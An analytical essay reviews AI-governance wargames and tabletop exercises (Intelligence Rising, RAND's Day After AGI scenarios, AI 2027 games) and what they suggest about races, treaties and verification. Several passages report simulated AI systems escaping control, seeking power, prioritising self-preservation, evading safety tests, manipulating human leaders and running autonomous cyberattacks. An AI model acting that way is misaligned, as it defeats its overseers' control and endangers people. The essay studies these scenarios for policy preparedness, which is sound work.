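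The finding is also less vulnerable to poor memory than most of the others. A facilitator could misjudge whether something happened in ten games or fifteen, but would probably remember the one team that stopped at the last moment. If 40 independent teams had faced the choice and none had delayed, we could say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate of delay among such teams was below about 7.5 percent (by a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of cases). This estimate is rough because Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many teams had the choice, and the teams may not have been independent, since the same three people ran all the games.

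The senior players in the Paris session were no more cautious. TIME reports that in the simulated year 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure that it was safe. In the game's story, the model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity. The team made the decision to deploy, but the outcome depended on the game's assumptions about how dangerous such a system would be.

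China spent years on safety checks in the online game that it won, but it had already crippled Alphabet, so waiting carried little risk. Teams in other games paused development earlier, before anyone had reached AGI or comprehensive AI services. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these pauses frequently led to better results, though they suspect that such caution is less realistic. Players were evidently willing to slow down in some circumstances, but they did not give up a finished system while a rival might still deploy one.

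Players may race partly because they are playing a game. One of the American players in the same online game agreed to support Alphabet's attempt to build AGI because this seemed better than letting China win, and later found it unnerving how easily this had happened. The player had thought that anyone who cared enough about human survival should be indifferent to which team won, but acting on this seemed wrong in what was meant to be a fun, competitive game. A real president would not have this reason to compete but would have others, including pressure from voters and generals. The finding is therefore strong evidence that knowing about the danger is not enough to make people stop in a competitive setting, but much weaker evidence about how often real leaders would deploy.

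### What the losing side does

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from completing radically transformative AI. The attacker was usually a government working with a company from its own country. For example, China and Tencent might learn from public research or spying that Alphabet was close, and then launch a cyber operation to halt the project or steal the technology. The facilitators expect the losing side to feel justified in attacking, because a country without any guarantee of its future independence may see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence. They became significantly more concerned about a direct military conflict over AI as they ran more games.

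Spying begins much earlier, in the first turns, when governments and, somewhat less often, companies use their cyber power to steal or sabotage research. They also use older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees. Late in the game, one side often leads in AI research while the other leads in cyber power and can steal what the first has built. Companies and governments sometimes combine their defences, but the attack may still succeed, depending on the dice. Players who had planned carefully for years were often shocked to find they had failed to protect their systems.

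A theft on the final turn can leave two finished systems instead of one. The thief may have done much less safety research than the victim, so the risk to everyone may more than double. The theft sometimes sets off further attacks and sometimes leads to negotiations. In other games nobody responds, and both sides roll to find out whether their systems are safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed researchers or deprived teams of their services, led to the loss of safety work and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy quickly. They also observed that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, and suggest that this is because other teams can see an army grow, whereas cyber power can grow in secret. The players also seemed to regard a cyberattack as a smaller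 breach of international norms. The rules contribute to this pattern by letting players hide their actions, but real governments can also hide hackers more easily than warships.

### Companies and their own governments

The teams usually divide by country. The people playing the Chinese government and a Chinese technology company, Tencent or Baidu, spend most of their turns planning together at the same table, even though the facilitator introduces them as separate teams and does not tell them to cooperate. The American government spends its early turns trying to persuade companies to join it. In the middle of the game, it may set up a joint organisation with them to work on safety or develop new capabilities.

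Towards the end of a simulation, governments often try to take more control. China nationalises its companies fairly easily, which can change the balance of power. In one example, taking over Baidu gave China a decisive lead in cyber power. Complete nationalisation is rarer in the United States, where the government usually ends up in a public-private partnership. The company often keeps the final decision on whether to deploy radically transformative AI, the most dangerous step in the race, while the government protects the company with military force and bears much of the risk.

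The facilitators' rulings help produce this difference. When the American government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitators require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress or a contest of soft power to represent the company's legal challenge. These assumptions about American politics are reasonable, but they mean that the finding that nationalisation is harder in the United States largely reflects what the facilitators already believed. The Chinese players' decision to sit together is more informative because no rule required it, although it may be better evidence of how Western players imagine China than of China itself.

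American companies deceive their government much more often than Chinese companies do. For instance, a company may sign a treaty against advancing AI before the necessary safety research is complete, then continue in secret. American companies can resist their government because late in the game they may have as much money to spend on AI research as it has, and more ability to do the research. The government therefore has to offer them incentives, such as favourable regulation. It very rarely uses the Defense Production Act, a law that can give federal agencies control over companies' operations when national security requires it.

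Autonomous weapons are a common subject of these bargains. The American government wants the weapons but depends on the companies' researchers to develop them. The people playing a company argue among themselves and sometimes refuse. In quite a few games they agree in return for resources, often doing the work in secret to avoid controversy. The resources help the company move faster, and the government gets a weapon that may alarm its rivals.

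Despite this evidence of corporate power, players often rejected the idea that a single company could grow rich enough to determine the world's future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may be a failure of imagination and mention the dominance of the East India Company in the 1700s. They acknowledge that it may also be a sensible judgement about markets and governments.

The closer relationship between China's government and companies seems to help with safety. Players tended to make the Chinese government at least as careful as the American one, and both governments were more responsible than the companies. When China won the race, it had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. They gradually became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if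 an agreement protected the autonomy of Western countries.

This is weak evidence about the real Chinese government, since most of the players came from Europe and the United States and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The mechanism is more plausible than the portrayal, because a government that controls its companies can order them all to do safety research, so none loses ground to the others by doing it. A government with that power might still not give the order.

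### Taiwan and the supply of chips

Computing power becomes a source of conflict in most games, and much of the conflict concerns Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize TSMC's factories, mainly because it needed computing power. In other games it blockaded the island or otherwise cut off its chip exports.

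Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Taiwan is important but does not usually decide the game. An invasion sets American companies back significantly, and China benefits if it can restart the factories. But losing chips tends to slow AI progress without stopping it. It also increases mistrust, so the world may gain time for safety work but lose much of the goodwill needed to use it well. Restricting chips would have a very different effect in a game where progress depended only on the number of researchers. The facilitators added a separate system for computing power at a participant's request but do not report how it changed the results.

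The crisis in the Paris session began when the American team blocked all chip exports to China to slow its rival down. The moderator then announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely, and TIME reported that within an hour the simulated world was on the brink of a showdown between two nuclear powers. Although the players chose the ban, it was the moderator who decided that it raised the risk of invasion. Many experts on China might agree with that judgement, but others might argue that a country cut off from chips would put more effort into making its own. A moderator who believed this would have produced a calmer game.

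### Elections and late regulation

A die roll decides each American presidential election, though the facilitator takes account of conditions such as unemployment, unrest and foreign interference. As an election approaches, American players often use their actions only to help the president or the president's party win. They have just two actions a turn, so this can leave the government with no AI policy for two simulated years.

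In the games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damages efforts to develop AI safely, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, because other countries can no longer rely on American promises. The amount of damage depends heavily on how the players portray the new president, and the facilitators found that even Americans were bad at switching quickly from playing one party's president to playing the other's. The games are therefore a good reason to ask whether an AI agreement could survive a change of government, but a poor guide to what a particular party would do. Gruetzemacher told Axios that safety can sometimes remain a priority if national security is defined broadly enough to include it.

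Governments also regulate too late. In the early turns, especially in games played before ChatGPT's release, players worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Some were still working on disinformation and data rules after companies had moved on to automating large numbers of jobs or building radically transformative AI. Global stability could fall from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because nobody had dealt with the harms of earlier AI products or because the United States and China had been attacking each other.

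The designers built much of this into the game. They wanted companies to race ahead and create new problems unless governments acted early, so the fall in stability shows that the rules work as intended. The players could still act early, and it is informative that so few did this effectively. Some struggled to think of effective policies. Others took strong action on safety in the first turns and then turned to other goals, as if the problem were solved. They rarely prioritized auditing the companies' research, even though companies often deceived them.

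The players' failure to regulate could have come from a lack of ideas, actions or interest, and each has a different remedy. Outside experts could supply ideas, as the facilitators recommend, but would be much less useful to a government that had already used both its actions on an election. To tell these causes apart, researchers could give some groups a list of possible regulations and others an extra action each turn, then compare how early each group began to regulate.

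## What do American participants advise when China seems to be ahead?

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants advise a fictional American president. Faced with the same Chinese AI programme, some advised outrunning or obstructing China, while others advised seeking an understanding with it. Their advice depended heavily on whether they expected a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain in power for whoever builds AGI first, and on whether they feared AGI more than they feared China.

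The exercises are much narrower than Intelligence Rising. Everyone belongs to the same government, and the group discusses one crisis instead of playing through a decade. The exercises therefore help show how Americans reason about China, but they provide little evidence of how China would respond.

### How the exercises work

Most of the exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet secretaries and other senior officials agree on advice for the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who runs the meeting. RAND asks only for light role-play, in which participants represent the interests and responsibilities of a post but may depart from them, and don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

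In the first of the two turns, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. Participants ask questions, then discuss their objectives, their options and the likely consequences. In the second turn, the expert describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the group advises the president again. The facilitator then asks participants what they think of their earlier advice. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that politics and technology have changed little apart from the changes it describes.

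Smith and colleagues chose crises because they think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly in advance. They expect American policy to develop through incidents that demand a response, so they want to know which judgements participants struggle to make in a crisis, which capabilities participants wish the government had, and which plans, or "playbooks", participants wish already existed. Notetakers record all three, including needs that participants only imply. RAND analysts who watched the exercises then compare the notes from several runs of a scenario and publish one report on them.

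The method is older than the debate about AGI. RAND used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before applying them to attacks on information systems. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a version in which Iran is in conflict with the United States and its allies. RAND ran this version six times in five months, revising it along the way.

By October 2025 RAND had completed 52 runs of the AGI exercises, using nine scenarios. Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, put the total at more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later gives the number of simulations only as "hundreds". *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption alone. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber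 misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) also used the method with officials in three European countries.

RAND chose participants for their careers and knowledge and divided the runs among different scenarios, so even large totals do not make the series an opinion poll. According to Girven, the goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

### Two Moonshots

RAND's first published report in the series covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants begin with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support. It has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

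In the exercise described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China is never clearly ahead. Participants see evidence of a Chinese plan and deadline in the first turn, and in the second an American company claims to have already reached the same goal. Both turns require them to decide how far to believe a technical claim. The Chinese deadline may reflect ambition more than ability, and the company has an obvious reason to exaggerate because it is asking for help. The paper reports that participants wanted the government to understand advanced AI, at home and abroad, well enough to make such judgements.

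The participants also argued about what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. American teams in Intelligence Rising similarly tended to back their companies. But the RAND participants also wanted a framework for dealings between the government and AI companies, so that they would not have to invent one during a crisis.

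American participants' advice depended on what they thought would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants' beliefs about first-mover advantage also determined how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis between the two countries harder to control.

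Two advisers can accept the same intelligence and still disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose both think that speeding up American AI would reduce the chance of China reaching AGI first by 20 percentage points but raise the chance of a global catastrophe by 2 points. The first adviser is 90 percent sure that the first country to reach AGI will keep its advantage, and considers a catastrophe three times as bad as lasting Chinese dominance. If that dominance counts as 1 unit of harm, speeding up prevents 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 units of expected harm and adds 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, so this adviser favours it.

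The second adviser is only 30 percent sure that the advantage would last and considers a catastrophe twenty times as bad. For this adviser, speeding up prevents 0.06 units of harm and adds 0.4. Even if speeding up turned a certain Chinese win into a certain loss, it would prevent only 0.3 units, so the second adviser would still oppose it. Better intelligence on the Chinese programme therefore could not settle the argument. The advisers would have to agree on how long an advantage would last, which is partly a technical question, and on how to compare two disasters, which is not a technical question at all. RAND has also built a mathematical model of the race around this trade-off between a first-mover advantage and the risks of AGI.

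Participants also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Some definitions require only human-level ability, while others emphasise the ability to become superhuman quickly. Someone who expects AGI to become superhuman quickly may think a delay of weeks could decide the outcome. In Two Moonshots, the participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Officials would normally use those procedures to check a company's claim to have built AGI, so these participants would have had less time to test the claim before acting on it.

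The participants' beliefs plausibly produced their advice, but the advice they already favored could also have shaped their beliefs. Someone who arrived wanting to confront China would find it convenient to believe in a first-mover advantage. RAND could test this by giving half the groups an intelligence assessment that any advantage would last for decades, and the other half an assessment that China could catch up within a year. If both halves gave the same mixture of advice, the beliefs would probably be justifications more than causes.

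Governments may also be able to make coming second less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller argue that an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, would itself seriously endanger the United States. They draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country that can ride out a nuclear first strike and still retaliate has less reason to launch its own missiles in a panic. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American progress. Both camps in Two Moonshots could support this, since resilience is useful whether a country races or negotiates. It would do little to reassure someone who thinks that the first AGI could overcome any defence.

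### Who launched the attack?

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, participants do not know at first whether China is their enemy or a country whose help they need. A huge cyberattack has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems in the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. RAND set the scenario in late 2025 or early 2026 and ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

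The advice depended on whom participants suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Recommended response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks to stop it from spreading | Close partner |

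The groups regarded these responses as incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to help secure the world's computer networks. If it wrongly blamed China for the work of a rogue AI agent, it would alienate the government whose cooperation it most needed. Waiting for proof was also risky, because participants feared further attacks, and this uncertainty made them lean towards more aggressive action.

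The American participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. All four groups doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a large scale. They did not know which ones were most vulnerable, and many belonged to private companies or came from abroad.

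Smith and colleagues present the need to identify an attacker quickly as one of their main findings. This finding was almost inevitable, because the scenario's writers withheld the attacker's identity and any sensible group would have asked for it. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because it shows why a government could not use one plan for all large cyberattacks.

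A week later in the story, the president's advisers learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows what they want. Every group wanted to strike back but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Some participants thought it might by then be almost impossible to respond well. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications network that governments would need in order to coordinate.

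All four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and thought a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI would help if it existed before a crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting America's weakness. These aims could easily conflict. If the United States sent more ships to the western Pacific as a deterrent, Chinese leaders might doubt its request for help, and nobody in the exercise was in a position to raise this objection for them.

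Most of the people giving this advice were analysts from RAND and other organisations, who filled 33 of the 50 places in the four runs. Government staff filled ten places, and current or former government principals filled seven. In the third run, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. The fourth run consisted entirely of current and former officials, so they also raised the points that came up in every run, such as attribution and the back channel. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, which makes it harder to attribute differences between the groups to their members.

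They plan to repeat the scenario under new conditions, such as giving participants the means to identify the attacker quickly. That would be much closer to an experiment. If participants who knew the attacker's identity still argued over the same responses, faster attribution would be less useful than the first four groups thought.

The biological scenario, Viral Uplift, produced a similar result with more people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an accidentally released, AI-generated virus has caused a pandemic, and several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. Participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI merely strengthened existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally, and on whether they preferred to restrict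 AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

Advice in these reports always depends on a few key judgements. RAND's analysts set out to find such judgements, so their content is more useful than the fact that they recur. The lists of desired capabilities have a different weakness, because participants didn't have to choose between the items. A team in Intelligence Rising that uses an action on cyber defence gives up something else, whereas a RAND participant can ask for better attribution, backup power systems and secure communications all at once.

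### Looking beyond the cabinet

A group playing the cabinet naturally looks for actions the president can order. Participants in Robot Insurgency repeatedly reached the limits of this power because they needed companies to shut down machines, grant access to networks and supply AI experts. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines what business and civil society could do themselves, drawing on observations from five RAND tabletop exercises, published research and interviews with practitioners.

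This produced different recommendations, many of which need no new law. AI developers and cloud providers could maintain separate teams to manage AI risks, with a formal route for passing warnings to senior managers. They could also document why they believe a system is safe. A smaller company that only uses AI could start by listing its AI systems, making a named executive responsible for them and ensuring that a person can override important decisions. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business with them. Employers and unions could plan retraining, and community organisations could help people get credible information about AI.

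Cibralic and colleagues base the general case for these roles on the exercises, interviews and literature together, so it is hard to tell what the exercises added. The recommendations still usefully correct the Principals Committee format, in which companies mostly ask for money or have to take orders. An insurer can demand safety checks without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree. However, a company that believes a Chinese rival is about to overtake it has a strong reason to resist those checks, as the companies in Intelligence Rising did when they postponed safety work. To show whether market pressure would still make such a company accept the checks, an exercise would need an insurer, a developer and a Chinese competitor, all able to act.

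### When nobody can answer for China

In RAND's Principals Committee exercises, participants can recommend threatening, spying on or negotiating with China, but nobody plays China, which is only described in the briefing. RAND writes the second turn beforehand, so in Two Moonshots the American company asks for help whether the group recommended a race or an entente. This lets analysts compare how several groups react to the same events, but the participants never find out what their advice would have led to.

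In RAND's exercise, a group that recommends an entente has largely finished its work on that question. In a negotiation, someone playing China might demand an end to restrictions on chip exports before discussing anything else, accept a pause but ask how China could be sure that the American company had stopped, or agree and continue in secret. The Americans would then have to decide whether they still wanted the agreement on the new terms, and some who had supported it in principle would probably change their minds.

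Two Moonshots also leaves the case for acceleration untested. Supporters may assume that China is already moving as fast as it can, so an American programme would not provoke it further. A Chinese player could prove them wrong by doubling the budget, stealing the American company's model or threatening Taiwan. The player could also do very little, contrary to what those who predicted escalation expected. Each camp relies on its own assumptions about China, and the exercise gives neither a reason to revise them.

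A RAND exercise is a deliberation, which reveals what people in one capital want, fear and disagree about. In a negotiation, each side also has to act on incomplete knowledge of the other, make promises that the other may not believe, and deal with the other's response. In one online game of Intelligence Rising, China's player left a line out of the Singapore Agreement. That could not have happened in a RAND exercise, because there would have been no Chinese draft to copy and nobody with a reason to shorten it.

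No one plays China in RAND's exercise. A real Principals Committee has no Chinese member either, so the format imitates the meeting reasonably well, though it omits what happens between meetings. Leaving China unplayed also avoids a problem in Intelligence Rising, whose mostly Western players often portrayed Chinese leaders without much confidence. But RAND's briefing writers also have to imagine China, and participants cannot question a Chinese decision-maker about the briefings' account of China.

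Some exercises include a role for China. On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis simulation alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. In the scenario, ambiguous intelligence suggested that an advanced AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, as did indications that China might have achieved AGI. Participants represented American bodies such as the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, and foreign actors including China.

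The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) concentrates on the American participants' difficulties in verifying the intelligence, choosing a proportionate response and containing the danger. One of them, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. This is a fair challenge to RAND's search for playbooks, although a plan that covered only contacting Beijing or isolating a data centre could still be useful. The report does not describe what the people playing China did or whether it changed the Americans' decisions. To be informative about bargaining, an exercise needs a China player with the power to change events and organisers who record how the other side reacts.

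In a wargame at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, an adaptive opponent exposed a gap in the American players' defenses. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how an AI agent playing China in a cyber conflict disrupted the contractors that moved supplies for the American military. When the American side kept defending a broad range of targets, the agent attacked undefended logistics software, including the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. The Americans then had to worry about whether their information was true, as well as whether their systems worked. A fixed second turn can expose such a gap only if its writers have guessed where it will be. The agent's choices are not, however, a forecast of Chinese strategy.

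RAND could fairly easily add a Chinese reply to Two Moonshots. A second group, in another room, could play the Chinese leadership and receive whatever message the Americans sent after the first turn. Its answer would replace part of the prepared briefing. With 13 people in each room, a two-hour run would take 52 person-hours, about the same as a twelve-player game of Intelligence Rising. The runs would be harder to compare because each would take a different course, but RAND could keep some in the present form and see whether people who received a Chinese answer gave different advice at the end.

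The two governments have meanwhile started to talk. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026). AI was also on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The participants in Robot Insurgency had asked for such a channel more than a year earlier, to deal with a rogue AI agent when both governments would know that they faced a common danger. It would be much harder to use in the first week of that scenario, when the American president's advisers still suspected China of the attack.

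## When do simulated powers agree to slow down, and do the agreements hold?

Players seldom agree to slow AI down, and when they do, someone usually cheats. The powers agreed to slow down the most advanced AI or develop it jointly in only a few of the 43 Intelligence Rising games. A pause held in one AI Futures Project exercise, but the United States in that exercise had much more cautious and competent leaders than the players expect in reality.

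An agreement is easier to reach when the players roughly agree on what the danger is. A team that fears losing control of AI has a reason to slow down even when it leads, while one that fears only its rival will mostly want a pause when it is behind. The leader also gives up the most by slowing down, so the others have to offer it something in return, such as safety research, chips or a promise to leave Taiwan alone.

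Both sides need a way to verify that the other has stopped, because a team that stops while its rival continues in secret may end up worse off than if it had never signed. A slowdown also ends at some point, probably with one side ahead, and the side that expects to be behind will want to know what happens to it afterwards.

Making AI safe does not remove rivals' fear of each other. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, played a game about very rapid AI progress at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, in November 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the AI Futures Project, helped to organise it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, Labenz recalls that the United States and China went to war in the game even though the AI systems were relatively benign. An agreement that covered only AI safety would probably have done little to prevent that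 war.

### Inside the AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project used such games to write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI surpasses humans at every task within a few years. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The writers worked through the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They found that the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing the subject.

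The exercise now starts in April 2027 of the published scenario. According to the project's description, quoted in a Meetup listing for a game in Munich, an American company has just built an AI system that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and is running its own copy. The designers chose this moment because it is the last in their scenario that feels close to a robust prediction, and because they expect governments to consider extreme moves only after it. The scenario was based partly on earlier games, and later games start from it, so a game that follows the same course does little to confirm it.

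The Munich session had room for 20 people. Its roles included Xi Jinping, the heads of several AI companies, the US National Security Agency and the *New York Times*. Each ten-minute turn represented a month. The game that Adler joined had a dozen people, and its roles included an American president, a chief of staff and a single player representing everyone working on AI safety. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated.

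One participant also plays the AI, whereas in Intelligence Rising the facilitator and dice determine what it does. This player randomly draws the AI's goals, which may be ones its makers would approve of, ones they would not, or a mixture. Adler rolled a character that was not evil but had to put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity. It became more capable in every round, including at training its successors.

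Because of this role, negotiators have to bargain without knowing how dangerous the technology is. A team that races and happens to draw a well-behaved AI may conclude that a pause was unnecessary, although the same decision could have ended in disaster with another draw. Adler also points out that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would probably have made better plans. A treaty that holds when a human plays the AI might therefore fail against a real superintelligence.

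According to the project's description, most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. Diplomacy looks no more promising in the written scenario, where a committee of officials and company leaders must decide in October 2027 whether to stop using an AI system that may be working against its makers. A Chinese company is only two months behind. Those who want to continue argue that America could slow down without losing its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project or negotiating "an eleventh-hour treaty", and that both seem extreme and unlikely.

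At this point in the story, China, India, Israel and Russia support a pause after European leaders demand one. It is easy for a country that is behind to ask everyone to stop. Two variants of the exercise have explored the harder problem of getting the leading country to agree.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

One player took part in both variants. In the first, the American leadership was competent and very worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership was the competent and very worried one, and it wanted to prevent both human extinction and American dominance of AI. China could not get a pause, and the AI systems took over easily.

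The player attributes this to the two countries' very different leverage. Leverage depends heavily on what each side can expect if the talks fail. If the United States proposes a pause and China refuses, the United States can go on to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China would lose the race and face the same risk, so it gladly accepts almost any deal that gives it a share of the future.

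When China proposes the pause, the United States can refuse and still expect to win. Even if the Chinese team led in safety research and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it had nothing to offer an American leadership that did not care about the danger. It could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. *AI 2027* gives China about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI in mid-2026, which suggests how unequal the designers think the two sides are.

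If this explanation is right, China accepts the pause because it believes that the United States would otherwise race and win. An American president who had publicly called racing suicidal would make that threat less believable, and China could hold out for better terms. The president in the first variant may have been in the best possible position because China did not count on the president's real wish to stop.

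The second game also suggests how countries can fail to agree about a danger even after a warning. Its AI sought power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which this system would have avoided anyway, so they did not detect its power-seeking. China therefore had no American test result to cite when it asked for a pause. Leaders in the game also relied on AI advisers, and the AI systems used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals. The player was unsure whether real systems would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises.

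These results come from one run of each variant. The AI's goals were drawn at random, so the second group may have faced a more dangerous system. The players' skill could also have mattered as much as their countries' power. Kokotajlo thought China could have been bolder and pressed for a deal earlier, although the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. At the Munich session's pace, players would get through nine months in an hour and a half.

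China may also have had more leverage than its players used. In the second game, conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Each month of Taiwan's chip production was then larger relative to what remained, so control of the island became more valuable. A Chinese government in that position could offer to leave the factories alone, which the United States would want very much. But the offer would also be a threat, and might cause the war both sides hoped to avoid.

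The organisers could learn more by running each variant several times from the same date and with the same hidden goals. Making both governments cautious would also be useful. Neither would then need convincing of the danger, so if they still failed to agree, the cause would have to be trust, verification or the division of power.

### The secret defection check

Intelligence Rising provides more games but few treaties. Its facilitators can test whether a treaty holds with a rule called the defection check, which applies after the United States and China have led the way to an agreement and the companies have supported it. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat, and indicates how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the players put into verification. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, at least one team with substantial resources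 for AI research usually defects.

Most agreements can have at least one defector even when most players keep their word. If each of four teams independently has an 80 percent chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent, so at least one team would defect in 59 percent of such agreements. With only two teams, at least one would defect in 36 percent. Adding signatories makes it more likely that someone will cheat, but companies left out of an agreement could continue their research without breaking any promise.

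The teams that cheat also tend to be the ones with many researchers. A team with few researchers has little to gain from a secret project it could never finish, so its compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's strength. Inspectors with limited resources should concentrate on the few parties that could build the forbidden system.

Privately asking teams whether they want to break the agreement may itself encourage cheating, because it suggests the idea to teams that had not thought of it and hints at their chances of success. The question is defensible, since real leaders might receive similar offers from their intelligence services or laboratories. Facilitators could measure its effect by asking only some groups and requiring the others to propose any secret violation themselves.

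Verification also requires players to use an action on setting up inspections instead of on strengthening an army or winning an election. Players rarely do this, so they have to rely on promises when the stakes are highest. When a broken agreement is discovered, global stability often falls steeply and the powers fight with cyberattacks or armies in the last minutes of the game.

Some games have better outcomes, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of one comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years, and then signing treaties with strict verification of both states and AI companies. The facilitators also found that agreements work best when governments have nationalised their companies, because each government can then order its researchers to comply, though deception sometimes destroyed the agreement even so.

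The treaty does not guarantee a good ending even if everyone keeps it. The facilitator usually still rolls a die to determine whether the final system is safe and the world can govern it. This seems a fair way to model a slowdown, which gives researchers time to work on a problem they may still fail to solve.

These findings come from a small part of an already small collection. The games with early trust may also have had friendlier players or a more patient facilitator, either of which could explain both the trust and the good result. The facilitators' advice is sensible, but we can't tell from their games how much each factor contributes.

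### What happens to the losing side

Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw strong and careful safety work come to nothing because the side that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from making its own values and dominance permanent. The facilitators therefore want agreements to guarantee each state's autonomy, whether or not it is a democracy. Leaders on both sides would have to accept that a form of government they oppose may last indefinitely, and players often find this hard.

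A guarantee of autonomy is harder to enforce than a slowdown. If one country breaks a slowdown early enough, the other can resume its own research, and this threat gives both a reason to comply. But the guarantee has to hold after one side has built a system that may leave the other unable to retaliate. For instance, China might promise that if it finished first, it would let Western countries develop their own advanced AI, perhaps with some restrictions. The West would need a reason to believe China would keep this promise once nobody could punish it for breaking it.

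Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building the commitment into the AI systems themselves. The parties would have to develop the technical safeguards together, then monitor each other's projects closely enough to confirm that the finished systems contained them. Both countries would have to give each other unprecedented access to their most sensitive national security work. A country willing to do that might already trust its rival enough to need the guarantee less.

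The parties would also have to decide what autonomy means. If China finished first and did not let Western countries build their own systems, those countries might have to use Chinese ones that followed Chinese rules on censorship and surveillance. The same problem would arise in reverse if the United States finished first. A promise to respect every state's autonomy would also raise existing disputes over who is entitled to it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Taiwan, the two Koreas and Russia's attempts to annex its neighbours' territory, and doubt whether even the dangers of AI would make these disputes easier to resolve.

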